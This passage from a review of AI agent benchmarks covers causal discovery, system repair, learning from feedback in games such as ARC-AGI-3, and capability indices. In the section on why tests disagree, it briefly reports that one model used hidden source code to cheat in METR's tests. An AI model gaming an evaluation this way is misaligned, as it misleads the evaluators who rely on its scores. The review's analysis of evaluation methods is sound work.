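Limiting how many samples an agent could buy at once also raised success, from 21% to 64%. The limit worked best at seven samples, close to the number a comparison needs, so the agent effectively no longer had to choose the sample size. Written instructions to run controlled experiments had a similar effect on three models that never ran them unprompted. With the instructions, those models found exactly the right causes in 87%, 73% and 40% of cases.

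GPT-6 Astra ran controlled experiments without being told to and succeeded every time on the same kind of task. Two other AI models also ran them unprompted but succeeded only 60% and 53% of the time, so controlled experiments don't guarantee a correct answer. Each percentage is also based on few hidden models, and the main comparison of six AI models used only 15 hidden models.

### Repairing a failing system

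An investigator often wants a remedy rather than a list of causes. *ACED* (Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues, October 2026) gives an agent 15 experiments to find out why a production system's output has fallen and recommend a fix. In one simulated greenhouse, irrigation runs at 12 pulses a day when about 26 would be best, which causes a nutrient problem that the agent can't measure directly. Canopy temperature and soil moisture also correlate with the yield, but changing them wouldn't help. Correcting the irrigation raises the weekly yield from about 690 to 1,040 grams per square metre.

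Each system has about 25 controls, and an experiment can set any combination of them on a batch of 400 units. Chen and colleagues measure a recommended fix by the benefit it recovers:

benefit recovered = (output with the fix − output without it) ÷ (best possible output − output without it)

If the output is 60 and could reach 100, a fix that raises it to 92 recovers 32/40, or 80%, of the possible benefit. That fix fails, because the pass mark is 90%, which requires an output of 96. The strict mark makes sense as a test of whether the agent found the right controls at roughly the right dose, but most managers would be very happy with 92. So a low pass rate doesn't mean the recommendations are worthless, and the average benefit recovered would be a better guide to their value.

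To be accepted, an agent must also explain the fault. It has to identify a measurement that tracks the hidden cause, list the misleading correlations, and give the direction of each effective control's effect.

Each system has one of nine causal structures. The table shows how often two of the models recommended a fix that passed, whether or not they could explain it.

| Causal structure | What makes it hard | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5.5 |
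|---|---|---|---|
| Confounded chain | A harmless correlate looks like the cause | 61% | 53% |
| Selection | The records leave out some units | 56% | 58% |
| Confounded reversal | The correlation points the wrong way | 56% | 38% |
| Instrument only | Only one setting reaches the hidden cause | 83% | 65% |
| Surrogate trap | One control improves the reported output but not the true one | 78% | 72% |
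| Dose window | Both too little and too much fail | 72% | 37% |
| Synergy pair | Two controls work mainly in combination | 61% | 3% |
| Competing causes | Two separate faults each cause part of the loss | 6% | 2% |
| Hidden subtype | A treatment helps one group and harms another | 6% | 0% |

Claude Opus 5.5 attempted 60 systems of each kind, while GPT-6 Astra attempted only six of each kind, three times each, so GPT-6 Astra's figures are less certain. The failures at the bottom of the table are still clear. Agents that find one fault usually stop looking, even when a second fault accounts for the rest of the loss.

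Acceptance rates across 12 models ranged from 0% to 43%, with GPT-6 Astra the highest. GPT-6.1 Sol reached 32% and Claude Opus 5.5 reached 17%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro and every model with downloadable weights stayed below 4%. Single runs are unreliable, since GPT-6.1 Sol's rate was 43%, 22% and 31% in three attempts at the same 54 systems.

Because the simulator can grade any experiment as if it were the final recommendation, Chen and colleagues could see how far each investigation got. In its first run, GPT-6 Astra tested a relevant control on its own on 94% of systems, but tried a passing combination of controls on only 50%. It mostly had trouble finding the right dose or a second control. Claude Opus 5.5 tested a relevant control on its own on only 59% of systems. Across all models, agents that had tried a working fix recommended it 95% of the time.

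Limited memory explains some of the failures. Agents normally see only their latest result and their own notes, although they can run code on all the stored data. When Chen and colleagues showed them the full history, GPT-6 Astra's acceptance rose from 41% to 56%. Poor note-taking can look like poor judgment, so an evaluator who wants to know how well a model chooses experiments should test it both with and without the full history.

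A companion test, ACED-Query, includes yes-or-no questions that name the relationship to investigate, so the agent only has to collect the data and answer. Nine of 17 models got at least 96% right with at least one harness. Gemini 3.1 Pro was among them, though it almost never repaired a failing system.

This suggests that deciding what to test is much harder than testing it, but the two tests also differ in other ways. ACED-Query has no hidden causes, and its variables take only a few values, so there is no exact dose to find. A cleaner comparison would give all agents the same failing systems and tell only half the agents which controls to examine.

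### How agents compare with simple programs

An agent's score needs a baseline, and the baseline programs in these tests are strong. Chen and colleagues wrote a procedure that ranks controls by their correlation with the output and then tests the top three in both directions. Over all 540 systems, it found a passing fix for 53%, compared with 36.5% for Claude Opus 5.5. On the smaller set, it nearly matched GPT-6 Astra. The correlations are often misleading, but they narrow the search, and the experiments then rule out the false leads. The procedure never fixed a system with competing causes or a hidden subtype. It also kept all its data in memory, which the agents couldn't do.

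The gap is wider in the linear version of Liu and colleagues' benchmark. A regression on observed data identified exactly the right causes in 98.7% of trials, while six language models together did so in 33%, with at least five times the budget. The comparison covers only 48 agent episodes. Regression does so well there because the simulation has no hidden common causes.

*Active Causal Discovery Benchmark* (Deb, Shah and Krishnan, 2026) sets the broader task of mapping every causal link among four to seven variables. The agent starts with a small set of observations, which usually leave the direction of some links open, as we would expect from the causal hierarchy theorem. It can then use a few interventions to settle those directions. The F1 score counts a link as correct only if its direction is right.

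| Method | F1 score | Share of submitted links that were right | Share of true links found |
|---|---|---|---|
| PC algorithm, then interventions on the least settled variables | 42.7% | 66.9% | 32.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 31.7% | 35.0% | 29.6% |
| Random guessing | 23.6% | 35.0% | 25.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 22.9% | 36.3% | 19.3% |

GPT-5.4's 22.9% looks like partial success only if the score for random guessing is left out. Guessing does well because the variables are densely connected. At the easiest level, five of the six possible pairs have a link, so an arrow drawn at random is right 42% of the time (5/6 × 1/2). With sparser connections, the guessing score falls to 16.9%, and Deb and colleagues plan to recalibrate the benchmark accordingly.

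The PC algorithm's lead of 11 points is statistically significant (p = 0.025), but Claude Sonnet 4.6 did better at the two levels with the least data. The results are weak evidence of what AI systems can do today, because the study tested only two language models, both well behind the current leaders, and used only eight hidden models at each level.

With statistical tools, Claude Sonnet 4.6's score here fell from 31.7% to 28.0%, because it ran more tests on the observations, intervened less and submitted fewer links. One likely reason this differs from Liu and colleagues' result is that the tasks differ. Observations can reveal the direct causes of one known outcome, but they often can't show the direction of every link.

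The same agents got a perfect score for efficiency. That score is the smallest number of interventions that would determine every link, divided by the number the agent used. It is capped at 100%, so an agent that never intervenes gets a perfect score. Efficiency should count only for agents that also get the links right.

### Are the variable names fair?

If a hidden model used realistic names and effects, an agent could answer from memory. Liu and colleagues avoid this by using random strings as names, as in the renamed planning problems. However, this means their test leaves out prior knowledge, which scientists rely on heavily, since a real investigator usually starts with some idea of which variables might matter.

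In the repair test, Chen and colleagues used realistic names but assigned the causal roles at random, so expert knowledge about greenhouses doesn't help find the fault. This seems harsher than using random strings. With about 25 controls and only 15 experiments, an agent can't test each control separately. A sensible engineer would start with the most plausible controls, but in these systems that wastes experiments. The correlation procedure ignores names, which may partly explain why it does so well compared with the agents.

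Some evidence suggests that even accurate background knowledge can make a model's predictions worse. In BoxingGym, models often predicted better after ten experiments if nobody had told them what the environment represented. Sometimes a model made a strong assumption, such as that a signal fades evenly in all directions from the centre, and kept it even when the data contradicted it. Gandhi and colleagues tested models from 2025 and earlier, so newer ones may be better at revising their assumptions.

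Both kinds of name are fair for comparing how well models learn from experiments, because every model faces the same handicap. They are less suitable for predicting how useful a model would be in a real laboratory, where its knowledge would usually help it find the answer. Chen and colleagues suggest adding systems in which such knowledge narrows the search without revealing the answer.

An evaluator could also test agents on the same hidden model with accurate names, with random strings as names, and with the accurate names shuffled. The gain from using accurate names instead of random strings would measure how much an agent's knowledge helps, while the drop in performance when the names are shuffled would measure how much it trusts that knowledge over its own results.

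## Testing how a system learns from the results of its actions

An agent can run a good experiment and then ignore the result. A high final score doesn't rule this out, because an agent that sends 90% of a company's complaints to the right department after a month may have done just as well on the first day.

### Ruling out other explanations

The simplest control is to plot the score against experience. A rising score does not prove that the agent is learning from its results, because the complaints may have become easier, or the agent may have been slow to apply something it knew from training. The evaluator can address the second possibility by making up a rule that no agent could know in advance, such as sending complaints about late deliveries to the legal department.

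To test whether an agent learns from the results of its decisions, the evaluator can run it once with true results and once with shuffled ones, so that each decision comes with the result of some other decision. If accuracy rises from 60% to 90% with true results and from 60% to 85% with shuffled ones, only five of the 30 percentage points gained depend on pairing each decision with its own result.

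The evaluator can also change a rule partway through the test without telling the agent. The agent's accuracy should fall at first, then recover as it learns the new rule. An agent that keeps applying the old rule has stopped learning, even if it was accurate before the change.

Even real success doesn't prove that an agent has learned how its surroundings work. In *What Do LLM Agents Know About Their World?*, Liu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) had agents complete tasks in text-based worlds, then quizzed them about where things were and which keys fitted which locks. GPT-5.1 completed 69% of the tasks but answered only 50% of the questions correctly, while Qwen3-32B completed 34% of the tasks and answered 59% of the questions correctly. The quiz may give inflated scores to agents that explore little, since the correct answer to a question about a room the agent never entered is that it can't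 know.

### Exploration, exploitation and regret

A system that learns by acting must often choose between the most informative action and the most rewarding one. The standard example is the two-armed bandit, a pair of slot machines whose odds the player doesn't know. Machine A pays $1 on 70% of plays, machine B pays $1 on 50%, and the player has 100 plays. Exploration means playing a machine to find out how often it pays, and exploitation means playing whichever machine looks better so far.

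Regret is the expected payoff a player loses by not choosing the best option every time. In the theorem about adapting to change, it referred to a single decision. Here it adds up over all the plays:

regret = 100 × $0.70 − total expected payoff of the machines chosen

Each play of machine B therefore adds 20 cents. The table shows the expected regret of a player who tries both machines equally often, then sticks with the one that paid more, tossing a coin if they tie.

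| Trial plays on each machine | Chance of settling on the wrong one | Expected regret |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | $10.00 |
| 1 | 40% | $8.00 |
| 10 | 18% | $4.90 |
| 40 | 3% | $8.10 |

A player who tries each machine once loses about as much as one who tries each 40 times, because the first often settles on the wrong machine and the second has few plays left to use what they learned.

Language models could already handle such problems by 2024. *In-context learning agents are asymmetric belief updaters* (2024) tested one in a simulated casino, where it also saw the results of another player's choices. Its average regret at the end was 0.02, compared with 0.07 for people in an earlier study.

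Unlike a casino player, who knows the options and that the goal is money, a player in an unfamiliar game may have to discover both the options and the goal. Because newcomers need some moves to learn the rules, it is fairer to compare a player's move count with that of other newcomers than with the fewest moves in which an expert could win.

### Games without instructions

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), from the ARC Prize Foundation, describes 135 games that test how a player learns from the results of its actions. At each turn, the player sees a 64×64 grid in which each cell has one of 16 colours. The player can press one of up to five keys, select a cell or undo the last move, and nothing changes until they act. Nobody tells them what the keys do, what the shapes are or how to win. A model is told little more than that it is playing a game and should try to win.

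Each game has at least six levels. The first is an easy tutorial, and later levels combine rules from earlier ones. The designers left out letters, numbers and conventions such as green for "go", so a player needs only basic ideas such as objects, symmetry and gravity. Random play should solve a level after the tutorial less than once in 10,000 tries. Of the games, 25 are public. ARC Prize uses 55 private ones to test commercial models and reserves the other 55 for its competition.

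ARC Prize tested candidate games on 486 members of the public in San Francisco. About ten people tried each game, with one attempt each, and ARC Prize kept a game only if at least two of them finished every level.

ARC Prize's statement that people can solve 100% of the ARC-AGI-3 games doesn't mean that most people can solve most of them. In its *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, the results for the public games, which are easier than the private ones, add up to 145 successes in 342 attempts (42%).

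### Scoring action efficiency

Action efficiency is how few actions a system needs to work out and complete an unfamiliar task, compared with people. If h is the human baseline for a level and a is the number of actions the system took, then

level score = (h/a)²

If the human baseline is 10 actions, a system that takes 20 scores 25% and one that takes 100 scores 1%. Without the squaring they would score 50% and 10%, which ARC Prize considers too generous to systems that try everything until something works. An unfinished level scores zero. Each level is weighted by its number, so the sixth counts six times as much as the first.

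The baseline was originally the second-best player's count on each level. Some of these counts depended on luck, because one early choice could rule out the shortest solution, so ARC Prize switched to the median among players who finished the level. It also raised the maximum level score from 100% to 115%, so that very efficient play on one level can make up for slightly inefficient play on another, although the score for a whole game still can't exceed 100%.

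Suppose five players finish a level in 8, 10, 14, 16 and 20 actions. A system that takes 20 actions would have scored (10/20)², or 25%, under the old rule and scores (14/20)², or 49%, under the new one. According to ARC Prize, the overall effect was only about half a percentage point. The new baseline still describes successful players rather than typical ones, because it leaves out everyone who failed the level.

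Only moves in the game count as actions, so a model can reason for an hour before pressing a key without losing points. The score therefore measures how much experience a system needs, not how much computing it uses.

### From under 1% to 100% in eight months

The scores below come from the benchmark's paper, from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* and from the leaderboard in ARC Prize's *Results*.

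| 2026 | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| March | GPT-5.4 | 0.2% |
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra, standard harness | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra, reasoning preserved | 99.9% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.7% |
| November | Gemini 4 Carbon | 99.1% |
| November | GPT-6.2 | 100% |

The March models' low scores reflect unfinished levels as well as slow play. ARC Prize stops a system after five times the human number of actions, and finishing a level at that limit still earns 4%. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.5%, so it finished at most an eighth of the levels, counting later ones more heavily.

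By September, GPT-6 Astra could learn the games from less experience than people needed. With its reasoning preserved, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. It kept notes on the positions of objects, the rules it had inferred and its unfinished plans, in a compact code of its own. But a run cost $17,000 to $23,000, or over $300 for each of the 55 games, whereas ARC Prize paid its human players about $13 per game attempted.

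Scores on the games no longer distinguish the best models from one another, because a system that matches the human baseline and one that needs half as many actions both score about 100%. Weaker models still score far lower, with Claude Haiku 5.5 at 2.8% in October and Grok 4.7 at 10% in September. ARC Prize points out that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world, and does not claim that GPT-6 Astra has human-level general intelligence.

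### What preserving the reasoning changed

In ARC Prize's standard harness, a model can keep notes in its visible replies, but its hidden reasoning disappears after every action. The other harness, the Provider Adapter, preserves that reasoning and condenses long conversations instead of cutting them off. GPT-6 Astra's score varies more between the two harnesses than between levels of reasoning effort.

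| GPT-6 Astra's reasoning setting | Standard harness | Reasoning preserved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The model was the same in both columns, so in the standard harness it lacked memory rather than the ability to work out the rules. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores*, about the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, explains that a model without its past reasoning has to interpret the game from scratch at every turn. The harness in that test also discarded the oldest messages once a conversation passed 175,000 characters. If each cell takes two characters, one grid takes about 8,200. At that size, the model could see only about the last 21 grids, while one of GPT-6 Astra's games ran to more than 700.

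Preserving the reasoning also saved money, because the model repeated less work. On games that GPT-6 Astra solved in both harnesses, it used about half as many tokens with its reasoning preserved.

Changing the harness can reverse a ranking. In July, Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% in the standard harness and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol then scored 38.3% in OpenAI's own setup. That comparison was unfair to Claude Opus 5, which didn't get the equivalent features from its own developer. The title of OpenAI's article also implies that GPT-5.6 Sol's score before the change was nearer 13% than 7.8%, so the 7.8% and 38.3% may not come from the same games.

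ARC Prize now reports results from both harnesses. The standard one is better for comparing models under equal conditions, and the Provider Adapter is better for predicting how a model will perform for a customer. But the leaderboard lists a single score for each model and doesn't show which harness was used. The 99.95% listed for GPT-6 matches the run with preserved reasoning, so the November scores probably shouldn't be compared with the 62.7%.

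The Provider Adapter, ARC Prize's own harness, lets a model use the memory-management features that its developer designed for it. High scores with harnesses built for particular games are weak evidence of general learning ability. With a harness from Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97% on a variant of one public game, but it scored 0% on another game with or without the harness. The self-reported 100% on the public games in ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* is similarly weak evidence.

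### Learning rules that defy common sense

Two benchmarks from October 2026 still find weaknesses. Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Learn2Play Bench*, wrote 20 text games with rules that no player would guess. In one, stealing a colleague's lunch leads to promotion and hard work doesn't. An agent plays each game five times, or ten if the game is hard, and can use what it learned from earlier attempts. Li and colleagues measure learning directly:

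learning gain = average score in the last attempts − average score in the first attempts

They average two attempts at each end for the shorter games and three for the longer ones, and repeat the whole procedure three times. OpenCode, Claude Code and Codex are harnesses designed for programming.

| Player | Best score | Average score | Learning gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5, OpenCode | 80.1 | 61.0 | 23.0 |
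| GPT-6 Astra, OpenCode | 76.2 | 56.1 | 23.8 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max, OpenCode | 72.5 | 51.1 | 25.2 |
| Claude Opus 5, OpenCode | 74.5 | 53.8 | 21.3 |
| Claude Opus 5, Claude Code | 81.8 | 62.3 | 27.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenCode | 57.0 | 41.1 | 14.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Codex | 74.3 | 54.8 | 22.2 |
| Claude Opus 5, no memory of earlier attempts | 53.4 | 36.6 | −5.1 |
| Best student in each game | 84.3 | 53.5 | 21.6 |
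| Five best students in each game | 75.1 | 47.1 | 17.1 |

The agent with no memory of earlier attempts is a control. It can't learn between attempts, so its true gain should be near zero, and its measured gain of −5.1 gives an idea of how far chance and uneven difficulty can move the figure. The gains above 20 are therefore real learning, but the two-point difference between Qwen 3.8 Max and Claude Opus 5.5 means little. Learning gain also favours players who start badly, because they have more room to improve.

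Li and colleagues conclude that the best people still outperform agents. This is true of the best scores, but the human standard is extremely demanding. The top human row uses the best of the 21 to 30 students who played each game, so it reflects luck as well as skill. Claude Opus 5.5 beat the average of the five best students, and its average score over all attempts was also higher than that of the best student in each game. Most students must therefore have done worse than the leading agents.

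There is stronger evidence that agents use their experience poorly. Some stop exploring too soon and settle for a strategy that partly works. After a few failures in a game about combining ingredients into gems, one agent running on Claude Opus 5 concluded that more valuable gems were impossible and kept repeating the recipes it knew. People varied their actions more, and after a bad attempt they set a new personal best on the next one 33% of the time, compared with 22% for agents.

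Other systems learn an answer instead of a rule. In some games, Li and colleagues changed the characters or layout between attempts but kept the underlying rule. With these changes, Claude Sonnet 5's improvement fell from 4.9 to 2.2 points per attempt, while Claude Opus 5's fell only from 4.1 to 3.5. Weaker agents sometimes kept choosing the same menu position after the menu had changed.

How much an agent improves also depends on how it stores its experience. Kimi K3 gained 16.9 points when it could reread complete records of earlier attempts, but only 1.8 with EvoTest, a method that rewrites the agent's instructions after each attempt. A summary can generalize too far from one failure. After one combination of ingredients failed, EvoTest's instructions ruled out many others, including one that would have worked. Claude Opus 5, however, scored higher with EvoTest than with complete records.

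### When the rules change without notice

*AdaExploreBench* (Wang, Lai and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents notice when something they learned stops being true. For each case, the agent sees several measurements and chooses one of four responses, ranging from weakest to strongest. A hidden rule determines which response is best. The agent can invent as many test cases as it likes and see how well each response would work. At some point, a new measurement replaces one of those that matter, and the effect of another reverses.

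On a scale where random choices score 0 and perfect ones 100, Gemini 3.8 Flash scored highest of the eight models, at 67.3. GPT-6 Sol scored 61.9, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 52.9 and GPT-6 Luna 35.1, and the average was 37. Among the six models that were clearly above chance, scores fell by an average of 27 points immediately after the rule changed, and by the end they were still 7 to 19 points below their earlier level. In 36% of the relevant episodes, the agent described the rule identically before and after the change. Agents found it especially hard to notice that a familiar measurement now had the opposite effect.

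Wang and colleagues then altered the test to find the cause. Forcing agents to try more test cases raised the average number from 34 to 54 but lowered scores by two points. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash also tried more test cases than Gemini 3.8 Flash and did worse. The number of test cases is evidently not the main problem. Agents may be choosing poor ones, though Wang and colleagues didn't measure the quality of the test cases directly.

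Keeping the rule fixed raised scores by an average of only 6.2 points, so most of the shortfall comes from not learning the original rule well enough rather than from the change.

Agents scored 9.4 points higher when they could see their completed cases. Wang and colleagues interpret this as evidence that agents reason well from information but are bad at acquiring it. However, the test's default version deletes each completed case and response from the agent's memory, leaving only the payoff, while an ordinary agent would keep that record. So part of the measured weakness comes from the harness, as it did when GPT-6 Astra lost its reasoning between moves.

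### Ignoring useful information

An agent may also fail to use information it has already found. Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, placed complete solutions inside the test environments of three existing benchmarks. In two, the solution was a file in the agent's working folder. In AppWorld, which covers everyday tasks such as managing email, the help text mentioned a command that displayed the solution. The models tested were gpt-oss-120b, GLM-4.7 and versions of Command A Reasoning.

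| Benchmark | Runs in which the agent came across the solution | Runs in which it opened or used it |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench | 79–81% | 37–50% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | 53–98% | 6–17% |
| AppWorld | over 90% | under 7% |

Engländer and colleagues had GLM-4.7 classify the reasoning of agents running on gpt-oss-120b and on GLM-4.7 itself. The reasoning usually didn't mention the solution, and the classifier found no case in which either model rejected a solution out of suspicion. This is evidence against one possible explanation, that the agents suspected a trap or thought using the solution would be cheating.

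More reasoning helped agents use the solutions they came across. On Terminal-Bench, gpt-oss-120b used 18% of them at its lowest reasoning setting and 46% at its highest. Taking away a file-editing tool also made agents more likely to use what they found, perhaps because they had to look around more.

### Do agents respond to feedback at all?

The most discouraging finding comes from Gupta and colleagues, who tested whether shuffling the feedback affected language-model agents that design experiments. According to *Biology-in-the-loop* (2026), feedback made little difference to how well several of the agents performed. If so, any success they had came from prior knowledge. But the paper also cites Wainrib and colleagues, who found that sufficiently capable models benefit a lot from feedback.

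One test used CRISPR screens, experiments that alter many genes to find the few that affect the trait being studied. In each round, the model chose which genes to test next, with or without being told which of its earlier choices had been hits. Every model did worse without this information. Hiding results differs from shuffling them, because shuffled results can also mislead a model, but neither would affect an agent that ignored feedback. The models were therefore learning from the results, although a system trained specifically for the task learned more.

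In *Does reflective LLM feedback survive a wet-lab-scale label budget?* (2026), a language model repeatedly revised the settings of a program that learns from laboratory measurements. Across 36 sets of measurements, the full system did no better than one that made random revisions, and repeated feedback had no detectable advantage over a single recommendation. A later search found better settings for 32 of the 36 sets, so there was room for improvement. The results are too imprecise to show that the feedback was useless.

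### Why the tests disagree

Differences between models explain part of the conflict. The models that ignored ready-made solutions are well behind the current leaders. Newer models can have the opposite fault. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol used hidden source code to cheat in METR's tests. AdaExploreBench also left out GPT-6 Astra and the leading Claude and Gemini models.

But the tasks must matter too, because the same models rank differently on different tests. Gemini 3.8 Flash came first on AdaExploreBench but scored 35% on ARC-AGI-3, far below the leaders. GPT-6 Astra scored twice as high as Claude Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3, even in the standard harness, but the two were within two points on Learn2Play Bench when both used OpenCode.

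ARC-AGI-3 is in some ways an easy test of learning. The same action in the same situation always has the same effect, the next grid usually shows that effect, and a rule that holds on one level still holds on the next, so an agent mainly has to add to what it knows. On AdaExploreBench, it has to discard something that used to be true, and on Learn2Play Bench it has to act against common sense. Neither benchmark has results for the leading models with the memory that raised GPT-6 Astra from 62.7% to 99.9%, so it is unclear how much of the remaining weakness that memory would remove.

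In laboratory tasks, a model may already know a lot about the genes. A few noisy results should then change its choices only slightly, so a shuffled-feedback test would show little effect even in a good learner. An evaluator can check for this by giving the genes random names. If feedback then has a larger effect, the model could already learn from results but had little need to when it recognized the genes.

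## Checking what the scores measure

Forecasting, planning, experimenting and learning each have their own tests, but one general capability could determine nearly every score. In that case, an evaluator could look up a model's general score and skip most of the tests, and a high forecasting score would be weak evidence of skill specific to forecasting.

### One scale for many benchmarks

Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI) combines scores from many benchmarks into a single number for each model. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method behind it. They apply the S-shaped curve from psychological testing to whole benchmarks:

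expected score = σ(α(C − D))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the slope. Ho and colleagues estimated GPT-5's capability at 2.65 and the original GPT-4's at 1.60. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 3, GPT-5 should therefore score 88% and GPT-4 23%.

A computer finds the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that together best fit all 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Epoch can then compare two models that were never tested on the same benchmark, as long as scores from other models link the benchmarks they were tested on. It rescales the capabilities so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at 130 and GPT-5 is at 150.

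Small differences on the index mean little. Epoch AI put Claude Fable 5 at 162.5, with an interval from 159.3 to 165.8, which includes GPT-5.5 Pro's score of 161.7. Scores also change as Epoch adds results. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives GPT-6 Astra 166 points, but *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports 169 by late October 2026.

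In *General capability*, Lewis (2026) objects that there is no scale of AI capability on which one more point always means the same amount of improvement. This is a serious problem for using the index to show that progress is speeding up. It matters less for comparing tests, because they can be compared using only the order of the models.

Ho and colleagues acknowledge that one number can't fully describe a model. Still, on benchmarks with more than 25 results, their method explained 71% of the variation in scores on average. Its errors followed a pattern, with Claude models doing better than predicted on a programming benchmark and worse on one that uses images. In Lee's analysis, GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 by two points overall but trailed it by three on software engineering, so the overall index could have misled a buyer who wanted a programming agent.

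### How closely forecasting follows general capability

The November version of *ForecastBench-Sim*, which scores forecasts about simulated worlds, provides the most direct evidence on forecasting. Across 24 models, its overall scores had a rank correlation of 0.86 with the ECI (95% interval 0.69 to 0.93). A rank correlation (ρ) is 1 if two tests rank the models in the same order and about 0 if the orders are unrelated.

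The separate tasks agree with the index much less consistently.

| Task | Rank correlation with the ECI |
|---|---|
| Micropolis, middling probabilities | 0.80 |
| Micropolis, rare events | 0.75 |
| Micropolis, numeric forecasts | 0.82 |
| Freeciv, middling probabilities | 0.18 |
| Freeciv, rare events | 0.34 |
| Freeciv, numeric forecasts | 0.59 |
| Freeciv, after a revealed fact | 0.38 |
| Starsim, no vaccine | 0.75 |
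| Starsim, with a vaccine | 0.67 |

In Freeciv, more capable models were clearly better at telling likely events from unlikely ones (ρ = 0.72). The 0.18 doesn't reflect most of this advantage because every model's forecasts were too low on average.

Models with greater general capability can also forecast better than weaker ones while all of them do worse than a simple baseline. A capability index can therefore help predict which of two models will forecast better, but not whether either is good enough to use.

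Tests of longer tasks show a similar pattern. Ho and colleagues found that estimated capability explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of METR's time horizons. Part of this agreement comes from the wide range of models tested. Epoch AI points out that the METR results run from GPT-2 XL, released in 2019, to Claude Opus 4.5, and almost any benchmark would rank models so far apart in the same order. The two measures could agree much less for models released within a few months of each other.

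### Holding general capability fixed

Taller schoolchildren know more words, because height and vocabulary both increase with age. Among ten-year-olds, the link nearly disappears. A partial correlation allows the same kind of comparison even when no two children are exactly the same age. It is the correlation that remains between two measures after removing the part that a third measure explains.

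For two tests A and B and a general index G, the formula is

r(A,B | G) = (r(A,B) − r(A,G) × r(B,G)) ÷ √((1 − r(A,G)²)(1 − r(B,G)²))

Suppose a forecasting test has a correlation of 0.86 with the index, a planning test has one of 0.80, and the two tests have a correlation of 0.75 with each other. If general capability were all they shared, we would expect their correlation to be 0.86 × 0.80, or about 0.69. The actual figure is only slightly higher, so with the index held fixed, what remains is

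(0.75 − 0.688) ÷ √(0.260 × 0.360) ≈ 0.20

With 24 models, the usual 95% interval around this 0.20 runs from about −0.23 to 0.57, so the tests might share nothing beyond general capability, or they might share a lot. It would take about 100 models to have even a 50% chance of telling 0.20 from zero. The result is also sensitive to small changes in the correlation between the tests. If that correlation were 0.70 instead of 0.75, the 0.20 would fall to 0.04, and if it were 0.80, it would rise to 0.37. The uncertainty is greater still because models from the same developer have much in common and don't count as independent evidence.

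ForecastBench-Sim's correlations with three tests of real-world forecasting have the same problem.

| Other test | Correlation with ForecastBench-Sim | With the ECI held fixed |
|---|---|---|
| FutureEval | 0.90 | 0.59 |
| Prophet Arena | 0.86 | 0.67 |
| ForecastBench | 0.37 | −0.25 |

The intervals for all three figures in the last column include zero. The first two figures are consistent with a forecasting ability separate from general capability, but they don't establish one. Even a clearly positive figure wouldn't establish one, because the ECI measures general capability imperfectly, and any part it misses would still contribute to the partial correlation. ForecastBench may agree less with the others because many of its questions come with a market price that a weak model can copy.

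### Why benchmarks agree

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* considers two explanations for why models that score well on one benchmark tend to score well on others, and benchmark scores would look much the same under both. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so improving it improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers work on all of them at once because customers want them all.

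Epoch looked for the combinations of benchmarks that best explain the differences between models. One combination, which gives similar weight to many benchmarks, accounted for about half the variation. The next was only borderline significant. Models scored high on it if they were good at operating computers and weak at vision and advanced mathematics, and the highest scorers were all versions of Claude. Epoch takes this as slight evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic had concentrated on programming agents.

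Foresight-32B, a small model trained to forecast, beat a much larger general model on Metaculus questions, so forecasting can improve without an equal gain in other abilities. As developers train more for one ability, evaluators can infer less about it from a general index.

### Inferring a profile of abilities

An evaluator can estimate several abilities from the pattern of a system's successes and failures, instead of giving the system a single number. Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026) did this for six AI systems in *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*.

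1. Define 18 cognitive capabilities, such as working memory and planning, and describe what a demand from level 0 (none) to level 5 (very high) looks like for each.
2. Take about 19,500 questions from 22 existing benchmarks and have two language models rate every question's demands. The raters did not agree on two of the capabilities, so Prunty and colleagues dropped them.
3. Merge capabilities that the same questions tend to require, which leaves eight dimensions.
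4. Record which questions each system gets right, and find the capability levels that best explain the results.

The last step assumes that a system's weakest relevant ability mostly determines whether it succeeds. Suppose a question needs language at level 2 and planning at level 3, and a system has language at level 4 and planning at level 2. If strengths could fully make up for weaknesses, the system's chance of success would be 62%, leaving aside a constant that applies to every question. Under the rule Prunty and colleagues used, it is 41%.

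The average estimates were lowest for action planning and simulation (1.99), instrumental reasoning (1.22) and object permanence (0.29), the ability to keep track of objects that are out of sight. The highest was for semantic memory, or factual knowledge (5.59).

This ranking of abilities is less certain than it looks. Prunty and colleagues don't assume that level 3 in planning is as hard as level 3 in language, so a lower number for planning may only mean that its levels are defined differently. The systems correctly answered 57% of the questions that involve planning and 59% of those that involve factual knowledge, a small difference. Most questions involve both, so the estimates depend heavily on the raters and on the weakest-ability rule. The method recovered the abilities of 20 simulated systems well, but those simulations followed the same rule.

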